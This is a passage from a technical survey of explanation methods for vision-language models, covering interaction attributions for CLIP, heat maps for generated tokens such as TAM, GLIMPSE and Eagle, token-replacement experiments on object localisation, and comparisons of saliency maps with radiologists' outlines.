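These results favour FIxLIP partly because the test resembles the way FIxLIP makes its explanations. FIxLIP fits its values to CLIP's scores on masked inputs, and the test uses the same kind of masking to check whether an explanation identifies the masked inputs that CLIP scores highest and lowest. This is a fair test of whether the additive model describes CLIP's behaviour under masking, but it does not show that the model also describes how CLIP processes the intact photograph.

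### Pair values from gradients

Moeller and colleagues compute interactions without masks. They start from the same four-term difference, applied to the whole image $a$ and the whole caption $b$:

$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

The reference $r_a$ is a black image and $r_b$ a row of padding tokens, which carry no words. This difference equals a double integral of the second derivative of the score along a path from the references to the real inputs. In a dual encoder, the score is a sum of products, $f = \sum_k g_k(a)\,h_k(b)$, and neither encoder depends on the other's input. The double integral therefore splits into two separate ones:

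$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \left[\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\right] (b - r_b)_j, \qquad J^a_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_k(r_a + \alpha(a - r_a))}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha$$

$J^a_{ki}$ is the average gradient of component $k$ of the image vector with respect to image feature $i$, and $J^b_{kj}$ is the corresponding gradient for the text vector and text feature $j$. Moeller and colleagues approximate each integral with 50 steps. They then sum the values over all features of a patch and a text token to get one number for each token-patch pair.

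Apart from numerical error, the attributions add up to the four-term difference. They add up to roughly the matching score only if the three terms with a reference are close to zero, which is doubtful for CLIP. In Cui and Fan's examples, mismatched image-text pairs scored about half as high as matching ones, so a black image may also score well above zero.

FIxLIP needs only the model's scores for masked inputs, although its sampling shortcut also requires the image and text vectors. The gradient method needs the model's weights and the gradients of every component of both vectors. In the FIxLIP experiments, it ran out of memory on CLIP with 16-pixel patches for texts longer than 24 tokens. The gradient method also attributes the score to the second-to-last layer, where a patch token already carries information from other parts of the image.

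Moeller and colleagues tested whether the interactions between an object's name and the image fell inside the object's bounding box. They used COCO, Flickr30k (a collection of captioned everyday photographs), and HNC, for which they generated short captions from a template. The results are for OpenAI's CLIP with 16-pixel patches.

| Dataset | Image-caption pairs | Pointing game | Median relevance mass |
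|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 3,500 | 79.0% | 72.3% |
| Flickr30k | 8,000 | 72.1% | 64.4% |
| HNC | 500 | 65.0% | 57.0% |

On COCO, the best competing method for pairs, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 54.6% on the pointing game and 38.6% on relevance mass. Multiplying CLIP's final patch and word vectors gave only 21.4% and 18.1%.

Localisation also depended on the model. A CLIP model trained on LAION, a public collection of web images, passed the pointing game on COCO 63.3% of the time, and 83.2% of the time after further training on COCO captions without boxes. Before the further training, average relevance mass ranged from 0.92 for sheep to 0.07 for snowboards. Moeller and colleagues interpret such gaps as differences in what CLIP has learned, but snowboards usually fill much less of a photograph than sheep, so a map that spread relevance evenly over the image would also score lower on them.

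In the deletion test on COCO, removing the patches with the highest values gave an area under the score curve of 16.3, against 20.5 for random removal. Three of the four competing methods did slightly worse than random. This is good evidence that the method finds influential patches, but the test keeps the whole caption in place, so it does not measure whether the method assigns those patches to the right words.

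A test with altered captions comes closer to that. Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in a caption with another plausible object, which avoids unnatural images. In 100 hand-made COCO examples, the matching score fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the attribution between the replaced word and the original object's box. On HNC, the score fell in 89.1% of cases and the attribution in 74.1%. So in at least 15% of the HNC cases, the wrong word lowered CLIP's score but not the attribution for the relevant word and region.

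This method did better than FIxLIP in the four-picture test when the text named at least two objects, but worse on insertion and deletion. According to the FIxLIP paper, the gradient method did worse on those two because it assigns everything to word-patch pairs and has no values for single tokens, pairs of words or pairs of patches. For the boat, it could link both the hull and the water to "boat", but it could not show that either one was enough on its own.

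### DIME, MultiViz and MultiSHAP

Three other methods also work on models that answer questions about images. Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *DIME*, separate a model's output into a part that each modality contributes alone and a part that depends on the combination. If $f(a,q)$ is the output for image $a$ and question $q$, the joint part is

$$f(a,q) - \bar{f}(q) - \bar{f}(a) + \bar{f}$$

Here $\bar{f}(q)$ is the average output for this question over many images from the dataset, $\bar{f}(a)$ is the average for this image over many questions, and $\bar{f}$ is the average over all combinations. This is again the four-term difference, with averages in place of blank inputs. DIME then explains each part with LIME, which randomly hides pieces of the input and fits a linear model to the changes in output. For the question "What is the table made of?" and the answer "glass", the image-only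 map marked a bottle, a wine glass and the table, while the joint map marked only the table.

DIME gives the model many inputs that combine a picture with an unrelated question, though it never uses a blank image. It needs $N^2$ model runs for $N$ examples, but it can store the outputs and reuse them for all $N$. It explains the image and the words separately, even for the part of the model's output that comes from their interaction, so it does not show which word belongs with which region.

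*MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) lets the user choose a word, takes the gradient of the output with respect to that word, sums the gradient's components, and takes the gradient of this sum with respect to the image. In one example, choosing "birds" highlighted all the birds. The second gradient is correctly zero for an additive model, which has no interactions, but it can also be zero when there is an interaction. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, note that second derivatives are zero in standard ReLU networks because these networks are piecewise linear.

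Liang and colleagues also tested whether interactions help people predict a model's answers. On a question-answering task, people predicted with 55% accuracy when they saw separate explanations for each modality and 65% when they also saw the interactions. The FIxLIP paper cites this work as evidence that people need interactions to understand complex multimodal models. The test had only three people in each condition, so it is weak support for such a general claim.

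*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) estimates the Shapley interaction of every word-patch pair by masking. Unlike FIxLIP, it computes each pair's interaction separately instead of fitting one model to all pairs at once. With 128 random masks, one explanation of a question-answering model took 70 seconds on a laptop. The algorithm as written draws all sets of tokens with equal probability and averages the results without weights. This estimates Banzhaf interactions, although Wang and Wang also mention sampling by set size. In the *GridVQA-X* (2026) tests, MultiSHAP located objects better than DIME and MultiViz.

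Wang and Wang summarise each example by the share of its total absolute interaction that is positive. They call a share above 0.5 synergistic and one below 0.5 suppressive. The average share across 500 examples from a question-answering dataset was 0.515. Random estimation errors around zero would alone give about 0.5, so this average is little evidence of synergy. A comparison with shuffled images and questions would show how much of the average is noise.

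Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, treat each whole modality as one player. The calculation is therefore exact and takes little compute, but it gives only the share of the output that depends on combining modalities and doesn't show where in the image the evidence lies.

### Relations between three or more elements

For the caption "a dog left of a cat", the evidence includes at least both animals and the word "left". Suppose the score rises by 1 only when the dog patch, the cat patch and "left" are all visible. With $p = 0.5$, the best additive model with pair terms has a constant of 0.125, a value of -0.25 for each player and 0.5 for each of the three pairs.

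| Visible players | True score | Pair model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.125 |
| Any one | 0 | -0.125 |
| Any two | 0 | 0.125 |
| All three | 1 | 0.875 |

The fit is fairly close, and a map for "left" would highlight both animals. But the pair values suggest that "left" has a separate connection with each animal, although it contributes nothing unless both are visible. Pair terms can therefore identify the elements of a relation without showing that they contribute only together. The FIxLIP paper contains a possible real example, where a patch showing part of the word "town" on a sign interacted strongly with both another patch of the sign and the word "town" in the caption.

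Adding terms for three tokens would be expensive. An input of 226 tokens has 1,898,400 triples. Thies and colleagues also show that, for a common way of estimating Shapley interactions by sampling, the bound on the variance grows by a factor of $n$ with each additional token in the group. Researchers who already suspect a particular relation can avoid this by using fewer players. If they group all patches of the dog into one player and all patches of the cat into another, they can calculate the three-way effect from eight scores:

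$$v(DCL) - v(DC) - v(DL) - v(CL) + v(D) + v(C) + v(L) - v(\emptyset)$$

$D$, $C$ and $L$ stand for the dog, the cat and the word "left". Everything else is held fixed, either visible or hidden. In the example above, the result is 1. A full test would also include the words "dog" and "cat" as players, which requires 32 scores.

Baniecki and colleagues also go beyond single pairs. They take an existing attribution, such as Grad-ECLIP's value for a patch, and recompute it with different words hidden. A word's Shapley value in this second game is its influence on the patch's attribution. They also calculate the influence of two words together, such as "black" and "dog", on a patch's attribution. Each of these values involves three tokens, two words and a patch, but is affected by any errors in the underlying heat map.

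Existing examples give little evidence about relations. Wang and Wang compare "A baby holding a banana in his right hand" with "A baby holding a watermelon in his left hand" and interpret the negative interactions as partly a response to the wrong side. The comparison cannot establish this because it changes the fruit as well as the hand. Changing only "right" to "left" would isolate the effect of the side.

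The model may also have learned the relation only partly. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) trained small models on images with one or two objects and tested them on images with three, where three left-right statements are true. The best model ranked a true statement first in about 83% of cases, but no model ranked all three true statements in the top three places in more than 15%. A weak three-way effect could therefore be an accurate explanation of a model that has only partly learned the relation.

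The evidence for a position may also appear outside both objects. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained linear classifiers to read an object's place in the order from the image tokens of generative models. The classifiers' predictions formed strips that extended from the object into the background. Hiding patches in the original image would still trace this information to the object, because the background tokens could not receive it if the object were hidden. A method that attributes the score to a late layer, as Moeller and colleagues do, could place the evidence for "left" on empty floor.

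## Tracing generated words back to image regions

When a generative vision-language model writes an answer, each token depends on the image $I$, the question $q$ and the tokens already written. The probability of the whole answer is therefore a product:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid I, q, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

An explanation method must specify which token or group of tokens it explains, and most methods hold the earlier tokens fixed. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "A cat is perched on a banana tree", with "perched" split into the tokens "per" and "ched". Once the model has written "per", it would probably complete the word whatever the image showed. A correct heat map for "ched" could then be almost blank, even though the image led the model to start the word. Such a map shows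 only the image's effect on that token given the earlier ones, which can be much smaller than its effect on the whole sentence.

### Attention heads that find the described object

The fastest way to map a generated token to image regions is to read its attention to the image tokens. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) combines this attention over all heads and layers to explain answers about charts, and reports that a deletion test supports the maps. On photographs, combining all heads can hide the useful ones. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the average map of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, was sparse and noisy, while a few individual heads consistently highlighted the object a phrase described.

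To find these heads, they give the model a photograph and a phrase, and record how much the last token of the phrase attends to each image token in each head. They discard heads that put little of their attention on the image (less than 24% for LLaVA-1.5-7B). For the others, they mark the patches with above-average attention, group touching patches into clusters $C_i$, and compute the spatial entropy:

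$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

where $P(C_i)$ is the cluster's share of all marked patches. A single cluster of twelve patches has an entropy of 0, and four clusters of three patches each have an entropy of 1.39. Over 1,000 image-phrase pairs, they count how often each head is among the ten with the lowest entropy, and keep the three heads with the highest counts.

Neither criterion uses annotated regions, yet the heads locate objects well. On RefCOCO, a box around the combined map of three heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated box in 86.5% of cases. Shikra-7B, a similar model trained to output boxes, reached 87.0%. It is essential to select the heads by counting over many examples. When Kang and colleagues instead chose the three most compact heads separately for each image, accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 87.2% to 67.4%, because a compact cluster may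 not lie on the object in the phrase.

These results measure plausibility. The maps record attention at the end of a description, before the model has written anything, and Kang and colleagues chose the heads for producing compact maps rather than for their effect on an answer. The maps can still help interpret mistakes. When the description referred to the third banana from the right, one of these heads highlighted both the third and the fourth, which suggests the model had not selected one.

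### Correct attention and wrong answers

Liu and colleagues found that deeper layers attend to the region with the answer even when the model answers wrongly. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, found the same pattern in four models and then tested a remedy. They used TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, with annotations marking the region that contains each answer.

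Some image tokens attract attention whatever the question is. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues divide the attention for a question by the attention for a general request to describe the image. They then divide the total corrected attention inside the annotated region by the average total for all boxes of the same size. This ratio was above 1 in most layers, and about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

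The models' accuracy varied with the size of the text. To test whether size was the cause, Zhang and colleagues cropped the image around the annotated region, enlarged the crop and gave it to the model along with the original image. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5.

| Answer's share of the image | Questions | Photograph only | With enlarged crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | 773 | 39.4% | 70.0% |
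| 0.5% to 5% | 2,411 | 47.7% | 65.4% |
| Above 5% | 1,186 | 50.7% | 57.0% |

Cropping helped most with the smallest text, as expected if the model could not make out the details. But cropping also identifies the relevant region for the model, so this experiment alone cannot show whether the model had trouble seeing the text or finding it. The attention ratio makes trouble finding it less likely, although a ratio above 1 shows only that the right region received more attention than average.

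Zhang and colleagues then used the model's own attention to choose the crop. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA from 47.8% to 55.2%, or to 56.1% with attention weighted by gradients. These gains are about half of the gain from cropping around the annotated regions. Crops chosen by separate vision models raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, so an added close-up has to show the right region to help much.

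On V\*, a benchmark of very large photographs, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 62.3%. Most of this gain came from a further step that computes attention separately for blocks of the photograph. Without that step, accuracy was 47.6%. Accuracy improved less on questions about counting and relations, because the method enlarges only one region.

The gains from cropping show that the regions a model attends to often contain useful information. If cropping corrects a wrong answer, the model probably made too little use of the region the first time, even though it attended to it.

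### Token Activation Map and earlier words

Attention maps start from how the model gathers information. Token Activation Map (TAM) instead measures how strongly each image token corresponds to the word the model wrote. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, whose team includes developers of CLIP Surgery, start from the features $F^v$ of the image tokens after the last layer. They multiply these by $w_t$, the weights with which the model scores word $t$ as a possible next word:

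$$A_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(F^v w_t)$$

The resulting maps often highlight objects from earlier in the sentence. In one example, the map for "fork" also covers a plate that the model had already mentioned. TAM therefore builds an interference map $E_t$ from the maps $A_k$ of the question and the earlier answer words, and subtracts it:

$$E_t = \sum_k \frac{r_k}{\sum_j r_j}A_k, \qquad s = \arg\min_s \lVert A_t - sE_t\rVert^2, \qquad \bar{A}_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_t - sE_t)$$

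The weight $r_k$ measures how strongly the features at text position $k$ indicate the word being explained. It is zero for earlier copies of that word, so that they do not erase the repeated word. Before the final ReLU, a filter removes isolated bright spots by replacing each value with an average of its neighbourhood, weighted towards the middle-ranked values.

Suppose the map for "fork" has values of 3 on the plate and 4 on the fork, while the map for "plate" has values of 6 and 2. If "plate" is the only relevant earlier word, the best scale is $s = (3 \times 6 + 4 \times 2)/(6^2 + 2^2) = 0.65$. Subtracting the scaled "plate" map from the "fork" map leaves -0.9 on the plate, which ReLU sets to 0, and 2.7 on the fork.

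The corrected map is clearer, but the model may have written "fork" partly because it recognised a plate, in which case the correction removes real evidence. The result also depends on word order. If the sentence had mentioned the fork first, TAM would have corrected the plate's map for "fork" rather than the reverse. Li and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference", but it changes neither the image nor the model's internal state, so it cannot establish what caused the model to write the word.

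TAM also uses the final features at the image positions, which have no effect on the next word because a standard language model computes it from the final features at the last position in the sequence. Similarly, CLIP's final patch tokens have no effect on its matching score. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that such features can mislead. They too translated the features of image tokens into words, and sometimes found numbers in the background that may have been counts of the objects. Replacing those tokens did not change the model's description of the image.

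Li and colleagues tested TAM on captions that Qwen2-VL-2B wrote for COCO photographs. For words that name objects, they measured the IoU between TAM's map and the area inside the object's outline. For function words such as "is" and "the", they measured how much of the map had low activation.

| Version | Object words | Function words | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 21.2% | 51.9% | 30.1% |
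| With subtraction | 22.4% | 69.0% | 33.8% |
| With filter | 24.8% | 43.3% | 31.6% |
| With both | 27.4% | 68.4% | 39.1% |

The subtraction mainly darkens the maps of function words. This is an improvement only if those words do not depend on the image, but the choice between "a" and "two", or "he" and "she", may well depend on it.

Li and colleagues say they measure plausibility, not faithfulness. They argue that deletion tests do not work for generated text because masking the image changes the sentence the model writes. This problem arises when the model writes a new answer for each masked image. Researchers can avoid it by supplying the original sentence and measuring how probable its words remain, but this requires many more model runs.

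### Gradients through a whole answer

LLaVA-CAM applies class activation maps to individual generated tokens. Li and colleagues describe it as applying Smooth Grad-CAM++, which averages a variant of Grad-CAM over noisy copies of the input. *MCA-LLaVA* (2025) describes it as combining Grad-CAM with attention maps to follow information through the model. Like other methods of this type, it gives a separate map for each token, so a user has to combine the maps to understand a long answer.

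GLIMPSE, introduced by Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, combines the tokens' maps automatically. It extends the gradient-weighted attention maps of Chefer and colleagues by giving more weight to heads whose attention coincides with large positive gradients. It also weights each layer $\ell$ by

$$\alpha_\ell \propto g_\ell\, e^{\lambda_d \ell}$$

where $g_\ell$ is the size of the layer's gradients and $\lambda_d$ sets how strongly later layers count. After computing a heat map $R_t$ for each generated token, GLIMPSE combines them:

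$$M = \sum_t \beta_t R_t, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{p_t\,a_t}{\sum_k p_k\,a_k}$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's confidence in token $t$, and $a_t$ is the token's average relevance to the words of the question. For example, if "mustard" has a confidence of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.4, and "jar" has 0.6 and 0.2, the products are 0.36 and 0.12. "Mustard" then gets three times the weight of "jar".

Using Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters, Shen compared the maps with regions people had marked as relevant to questions. The rank correlation was 0.250 for GLIMPSE and 0.171 for the best competing method, a version of Chefer and colleagues' method restricted to the last twelve layers. Chefer and colleagues' method had a negative correlation when it used all layers.

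GLIMPSE uses every layer, but its depth weighting gives the early ones almost no influence. Ignoring gradients, the last 20 of about 64 layers receive 98% of the weight at the reported setting of $\lambda_d = 0.2$. Removing the depth weighting made the correlation negative (-0.167). Shen reports the settings that scored best, so tuning may account for part of GLIMPSE's lead.

In the deletion and insertion tests, Shen kept the answer fixed and recorded its average log-probability. GLIMPSE did better than the other methods, but the human maps did slightly better still. With the top 30% of patches removed, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.617 for GLIMPSE and 0.589 for the human maps. This may be partly because human maps are smooth, so deletion removes whole objects instead of scattered patches.

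The human maps and GLIMPSE sometimes highlighted different evidence. For a question about the type of tennis court in a picture, people marked the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines. The model correctly identified the court as clay. The surface is better evidence for that answer than the player, so a low plausibility score would be misleading here. Repainting the surface in the picture would be a stronger test of whether the model used it.

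Weighting words by confidence is less suitable for studying errors. In one answer, the model mentioned noodles that were not in the picture. GLIMPSE gave this word little weight because the model had low confidence in it, so the combined map does little to explain why the word appeared. A user investigating the error would need the separate map for "noodles".

### Eagle's search for sufficient and necessary regions

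Eagle, the method of Chen and colleagues, needs neither gradients nor attention weights. It divides the image into irregular regions of similar colour, called superpixels, and searches for a small set $S$ that supports the chosen words. If $V$ is the set of all regions, Eagle scores each candidate by

$$F(S) = \sum_t p(y_t \mid S) + \sum_t \left[1 - p(y_t \mid V \setminus S)\right]$$

with the question and the earlier words held fixed. The first sum is high if the selected regions are sufficient for the words, and the second is high if the words become improbable without them. Eagle starts with no regions and repeatedly adds the one that raises $F$ most. Ranking 50 regions this way requires 1,275 candidate sets. The increase from each region determines its brightness in the heat map.

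Using both sums helps when either of two regions is enough for the answer. In the earlier boat example, some methods missed the hull, the water or both. Suppose the word "boat" has a probability of 0.9 if either the hull or the water is visible and 0.1 otherwise. The table compares this with a model that needs both regions.

| Selected regions | Either is enough: sufficient + necessary | Both needed: sufficient + necessary |
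|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Hull | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 |
| Hull and water | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |

In both cases, the hull and the water each add 0.8, so Eagle highlights both. Because the totals are identical, the map does not show whether the model needs both regions or only one. Reporting the two sums separately would distinguish the cases without more model runs.

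Chen and colleagues compared Eagle with LLaVA-CAM and iGOS++, which optimises a mask over the image using integrated gradients. The table shows results for captions of COCO photographs.

| Model | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.530 | 0.532 | 15 s | 37 GB |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | iGOS++ | 0.529 | 0.517 | 36 s | 48 GB |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Eagle | 0.597 | 0.455 | 258 s | 16 GB |
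| InternVL3.5 4B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.612 | 0.624 | 54 s | 82 GB |
| InternVL3.5 4B | iGOS++ | 0.627 | 0.573 | 40 s | 61 GB |
| InternVL3.5 4B | Eagle | 0.767 | 0.465 | 804 s | 12 GB |

LLaVA-CAM's insertion score is slightly below its deletion score on both models, which is no better than a random ranking if the curves cover the whole image. Eagle does much better, but its search maximises nearly the same quantities that the test measures, namely high probability with the selected regions and low probability without them. Its result shows that the search works. The fairly small difference for LLaVA-1.5 also suggests that much of the caption remains probable whatever part of the image is visible. Eagle's lead over TAM in the pointing game (36% with boxes and 43% with masks) is more independent evidence, but only of plausibility.

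Eagle also estimates how much each word depends on the image. It adds the regions in ranked order, records the word's probability at each step, subtracts the lowest of these probabilities from each one, and sums the differences. A word whose probability never changes scores zero, which should mean that the model generated it from language alone.

As defined, however, the sequence starts with the first region rather than a blank image. If the first region raises the probability of "cat" from 0.1 to 0.9 and the probability stays there, every difference is zero. "Cat" then gets the same score as a word whose probability doesn't depend on the image. Starting the sequence with the blank image would correct this.

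### Replacing the tokens of an object

Heat maps over image tokens rely on the assumption that information about an object stays at the object's position. This assumption could be wrong, because the image encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives them. Neo and colleagues tested it in 2024 by replacing chosen image tokens with an average token computed from many other images.

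In LLaVA-1.5, replacing the image tokens of a small object, about 13 on average, removed the object from 33% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Replacing the surrounding tokens as well, about 33 in total, raised this to 72%. Replacing 40 tokens chosen by integrated gradients gave 49%, and replacing 40 random tokens gave 2%. The information was therefore mostly near the object, but some of it had spread to neighbouring patches.

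Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, extended this work to boxes that models write as text. They studied two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and the newer InternVL-3.5 8B. They used COCO photographs with corrected annotations and only one object of the requested kind. For each photograph, they made a control version by using the inpainting model LaMa to replace the object with plausible background. They kept an object only if all three models recognised it in the original and none did in the control, which left 2,248 objects in 1,720 photographs.

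The models were asked to give a bounding box for a named object and to list the objects in the picture. The box score is the average success rate at IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The object's tokens made up about 8% of all image tokens in LLaVA. InternVL receives a small version of the whole image and enlarged sections of it, and the object's tokens made up 13% and 10% of the tokens from these, respectively.

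| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-7B: boxes | LLaVA-7B: lists | InternVL: boxes | InternVL: lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 58.1% | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| Object | 5.9% | 19.4% | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Object and one surrounding ring | 0.7% | 11.3% | 3.8% | 23.7% |
| Object without its outer ring | 31.7% | 55.3% | 72.4% | 81.9% |
| Integrated gradients, 8% | 15.8% | 44.0% | 30.1% | 74.7% |
| Integrated gradients, 16% | 8.8% | 37.3% | 16.2% | 71.0% |
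| Random, 8% | 35.1% | 56.6% | 71.7% | 83.1% |

Replacing the object's tokens greatly reduces performance on both tasks, while replacing a similar share of random tokens has almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the models need information from the object's token positions. Replacing the tokens that integrated gradients ranks highest reduces performance far more than replacing random ones. For LLaVA-7B, however, it has less effect than replacing the same share of tokens on the object, possibly because enough of the object remains for the model to recognise it.

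The results were similar on a second dataset, Pascal VOC, where LLaVA-7B's box score fell from 52.4% to 9.5% without the object's tokens. For InternVL, however, replacing the tokens selected by integrated gradients lowered the score almost as much as replacing the object's tokens (from 85.8% to 27.0% and 26.4%, respectively).

Schaumlöffel and colleagues excluded objects that a model still reported after LaMa had painted them out, so the remaining answers were already known to depend on the object. The experiment therefore shows where the language model finds information about the object, but not how often models rely on the object instead of its surroundings in ordinary photographs.

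### How far the "container" explanation holds

Schaumlöffel and colleagues propose that the models locate objects by "containerization", in which tokens with features of the object mark out an area and the model draws a box around it, regardless of how the features are arranged inside. To test this, they copied random object tokens into the ring around the object. All the models produced larger boxes, which grew roughly in step with the added area.

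They also shuffled the tokens, either throughout the image or only within the object.

| Shuffled tokens | LLaVA-7B: boxes | LLaVA-13B: boxes | InternVL: boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Within the object | 35.3% | 45.2% | 37.7% |
| Whole image | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

The explanation fits LLaVA well, since shuffling within the object makes almost no difference. The same change cuts InternVL's score by almost half. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call the drop slight, which is accurate only for the LLaVA models. InternVL's box still depends on the object's area, as the copying experiment shows, but also on the arrangement within it.

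InternVL may use details at the object's edge to place its boxes more precisely. Shuffling moves those details into the interior, which would lower LLaVA's score only a little if its boxes were already imprecise. InternVL also combines each block of four image tokens into one and receives most objects in two views, which shuffling can make inconsistent. Separate results for the three required IoUs would help test the first explanation. If shuffling only makes the boxes less precise, the score at an IoU of 0.5 should fall much less than the score at 0.9.

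Shuffling the whole image barely affected the lists of objects, and LLaVA-7B's score rose from 58.1% to 62.4%. A model can therefore name an object without using its position as evidence, although a heat map can still show which tokens carried the information.

### Heads that affect the answer

To find out which attention heads carry the information, Schaumlöffel and colleagues ran each model on 50 photographs and their controls. They copied the output of one head from the run with the object into the run without it, and measured how far this restored the correct answer:

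$$MF = \frac{P_{control} - P_{copied}}{P_{control} - P_{original}}$$

$P$ is the perplexity of the correct answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability. If $P$ is 10 for the control, 4 for the original and 7 after copying, the head has restored half of the difference.

Only a few heads had a large effect, mostly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL. The heads for writing boxes were largely different from those for recognising objects. The top ten heads for each task had two in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Switching off the most important heads damaged the boxes far more than switching off the same number of unimportant ones. Switching off the recognition heads also damaged the boxes, which suggests that the models first identify an object and then determine its extent.

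The two heads that Kang and colleagues ranked highest in LLaVA-1.5-7B are both in layer 14, within the range of layers where Schaumlöffel and colleagues found the largest effects. Comparing the two rankings would show whether the same heads rank highest in both. They may not, because a head that attends to the right place may contribute little, and an important head may pass on information that other heads have gathered.

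A map of the last token's direct attention to the image can miss part of the route that image information takes to the answer. When Neo and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the object and its surroundings in every layer, LLaVA-1.5 still gave 67% of its previously correct answers. Some of the information probably reached the last token through the words of the question, which could still attend to the object.

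### Boxes that models write

A user can also ask a model to draw a box around its evidence. *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) tested this with captions that contained errors. The models had to explain each error and draw a box around the part of the image that showed it. GPT-5 scored 70 out of 100 for its explanations, but only 17.4% of its boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated region. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 62 for its explanations, and 22.8% of its boxes met that threshold.

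GPT-5 also graded the explanations, including its own, so the comparison between models may favour it. Some errors have no obvious location, which makes the gap between explanations and boxes less surprising. If a caption mentions a dog that is not in the picture, annotators must choose a region that shows its absence. But the examples include both a correct explanation with a badly placed box and a partly wrong explanation with a plausible box.

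Further training improved a model's ability to draw the expected box much more than its ability to explain the error. After Gao and colleagues trained the model on annotated examples, the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 rose from 12.1% to 30.2%, while the explanation score rose only from 54 to 58.

The separate heads for boxes and recognition support the same conclusion. As in the tennis racket example, a correct box shows that the model can find the object when asked, but not that its earlier answer used that region. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked whether an object was in a picture from which LaMa had removed it, the three models answered "yes" in 56% to 70% of cases. Those answers could not have relied on the object itself, though they may have relied on traces LaMa left, such as shadows.

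Researchers would have to test a written box like any other highlighted region before using it as an explanation. They could record the probability of the original answer, replace the image tokens inside the box, and ask the question again. For comparison, they could replace the same number of tokens elsewhere. If the answer becomes much less probable only when the box's tokens are replaced, the box contains evidence that the model used. If the probability doesn't change, the box may still be correct, but the model had enough information without it.

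## Using anatomy, gaze, gestures and segmentation to sharpen heat maps

Besides the boxes a model writes itself, researchers can use location information from outside the model, such as the outline of the lungs, the points where a radiologist looked or the direction of a pointing finger. How they use this information determines what the resulting heat map describes.

| Use of the outside signal | Does the map still describe the original model? |
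|---|---|
| Correcting a finished map | Only if the correction removes errors of the explanation method |
| Choosing which regions to perturb | Yes for the regions tested, but not for those left out |
| Training the model on chosen regions | No, it describes a new model |

Much of this work concerns medical imaging, where a bright spot outside the relevant organ looks like an obvious mistake.

### How maps compare with radiologists

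In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) asked two groups of radiologists to outline ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. One group's outlines served as the reference and the other's as a human benchmark. Of seven heat-map methods for image classifiers, Grad-CAM generally did best, but its average IoU was 26.6% below the human benchmark and its pointing-game score 29.4% below. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For tubes and other support devices, the classifier ranked images with a device above those without one almost perfectly (0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the map's highest value lay on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Saporta and colleagues note that either the model or the heat-map method may cause such misses.

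In newer comparisons, heat maps still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital. On 520 findings from the benchmark of Saporta and colleagues, Grad-CAM passed the pointing game in 57.5% of cases for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Among vision-language models, *XBench* (2025) reports an average pointing-game score of 7.4% for the general-purpose CLIP, and the best results for models whose text tokens attend to image patches during training.

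Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether an anatomically sensible map indicates a correct prediction. They scored each map by dividing the share of its total heat inside the chest by the chest's share of the image, so an even map scores 1. For the convolutional network, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and false alarms. At the training hospital, the score separated correct alarms from false ones no better than chance (0.484), while the model's confidence separated them better (0.646). The score was somewhat informative at two hospitals in Vietnam (0.618), but a rule fitted at the training hospital weighted it in the wrong direction and made error detection worse.

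A false alarm can come from strong but misleading evidence inside the chest, so moving the heat map into the chest would not help a reader notice the error.

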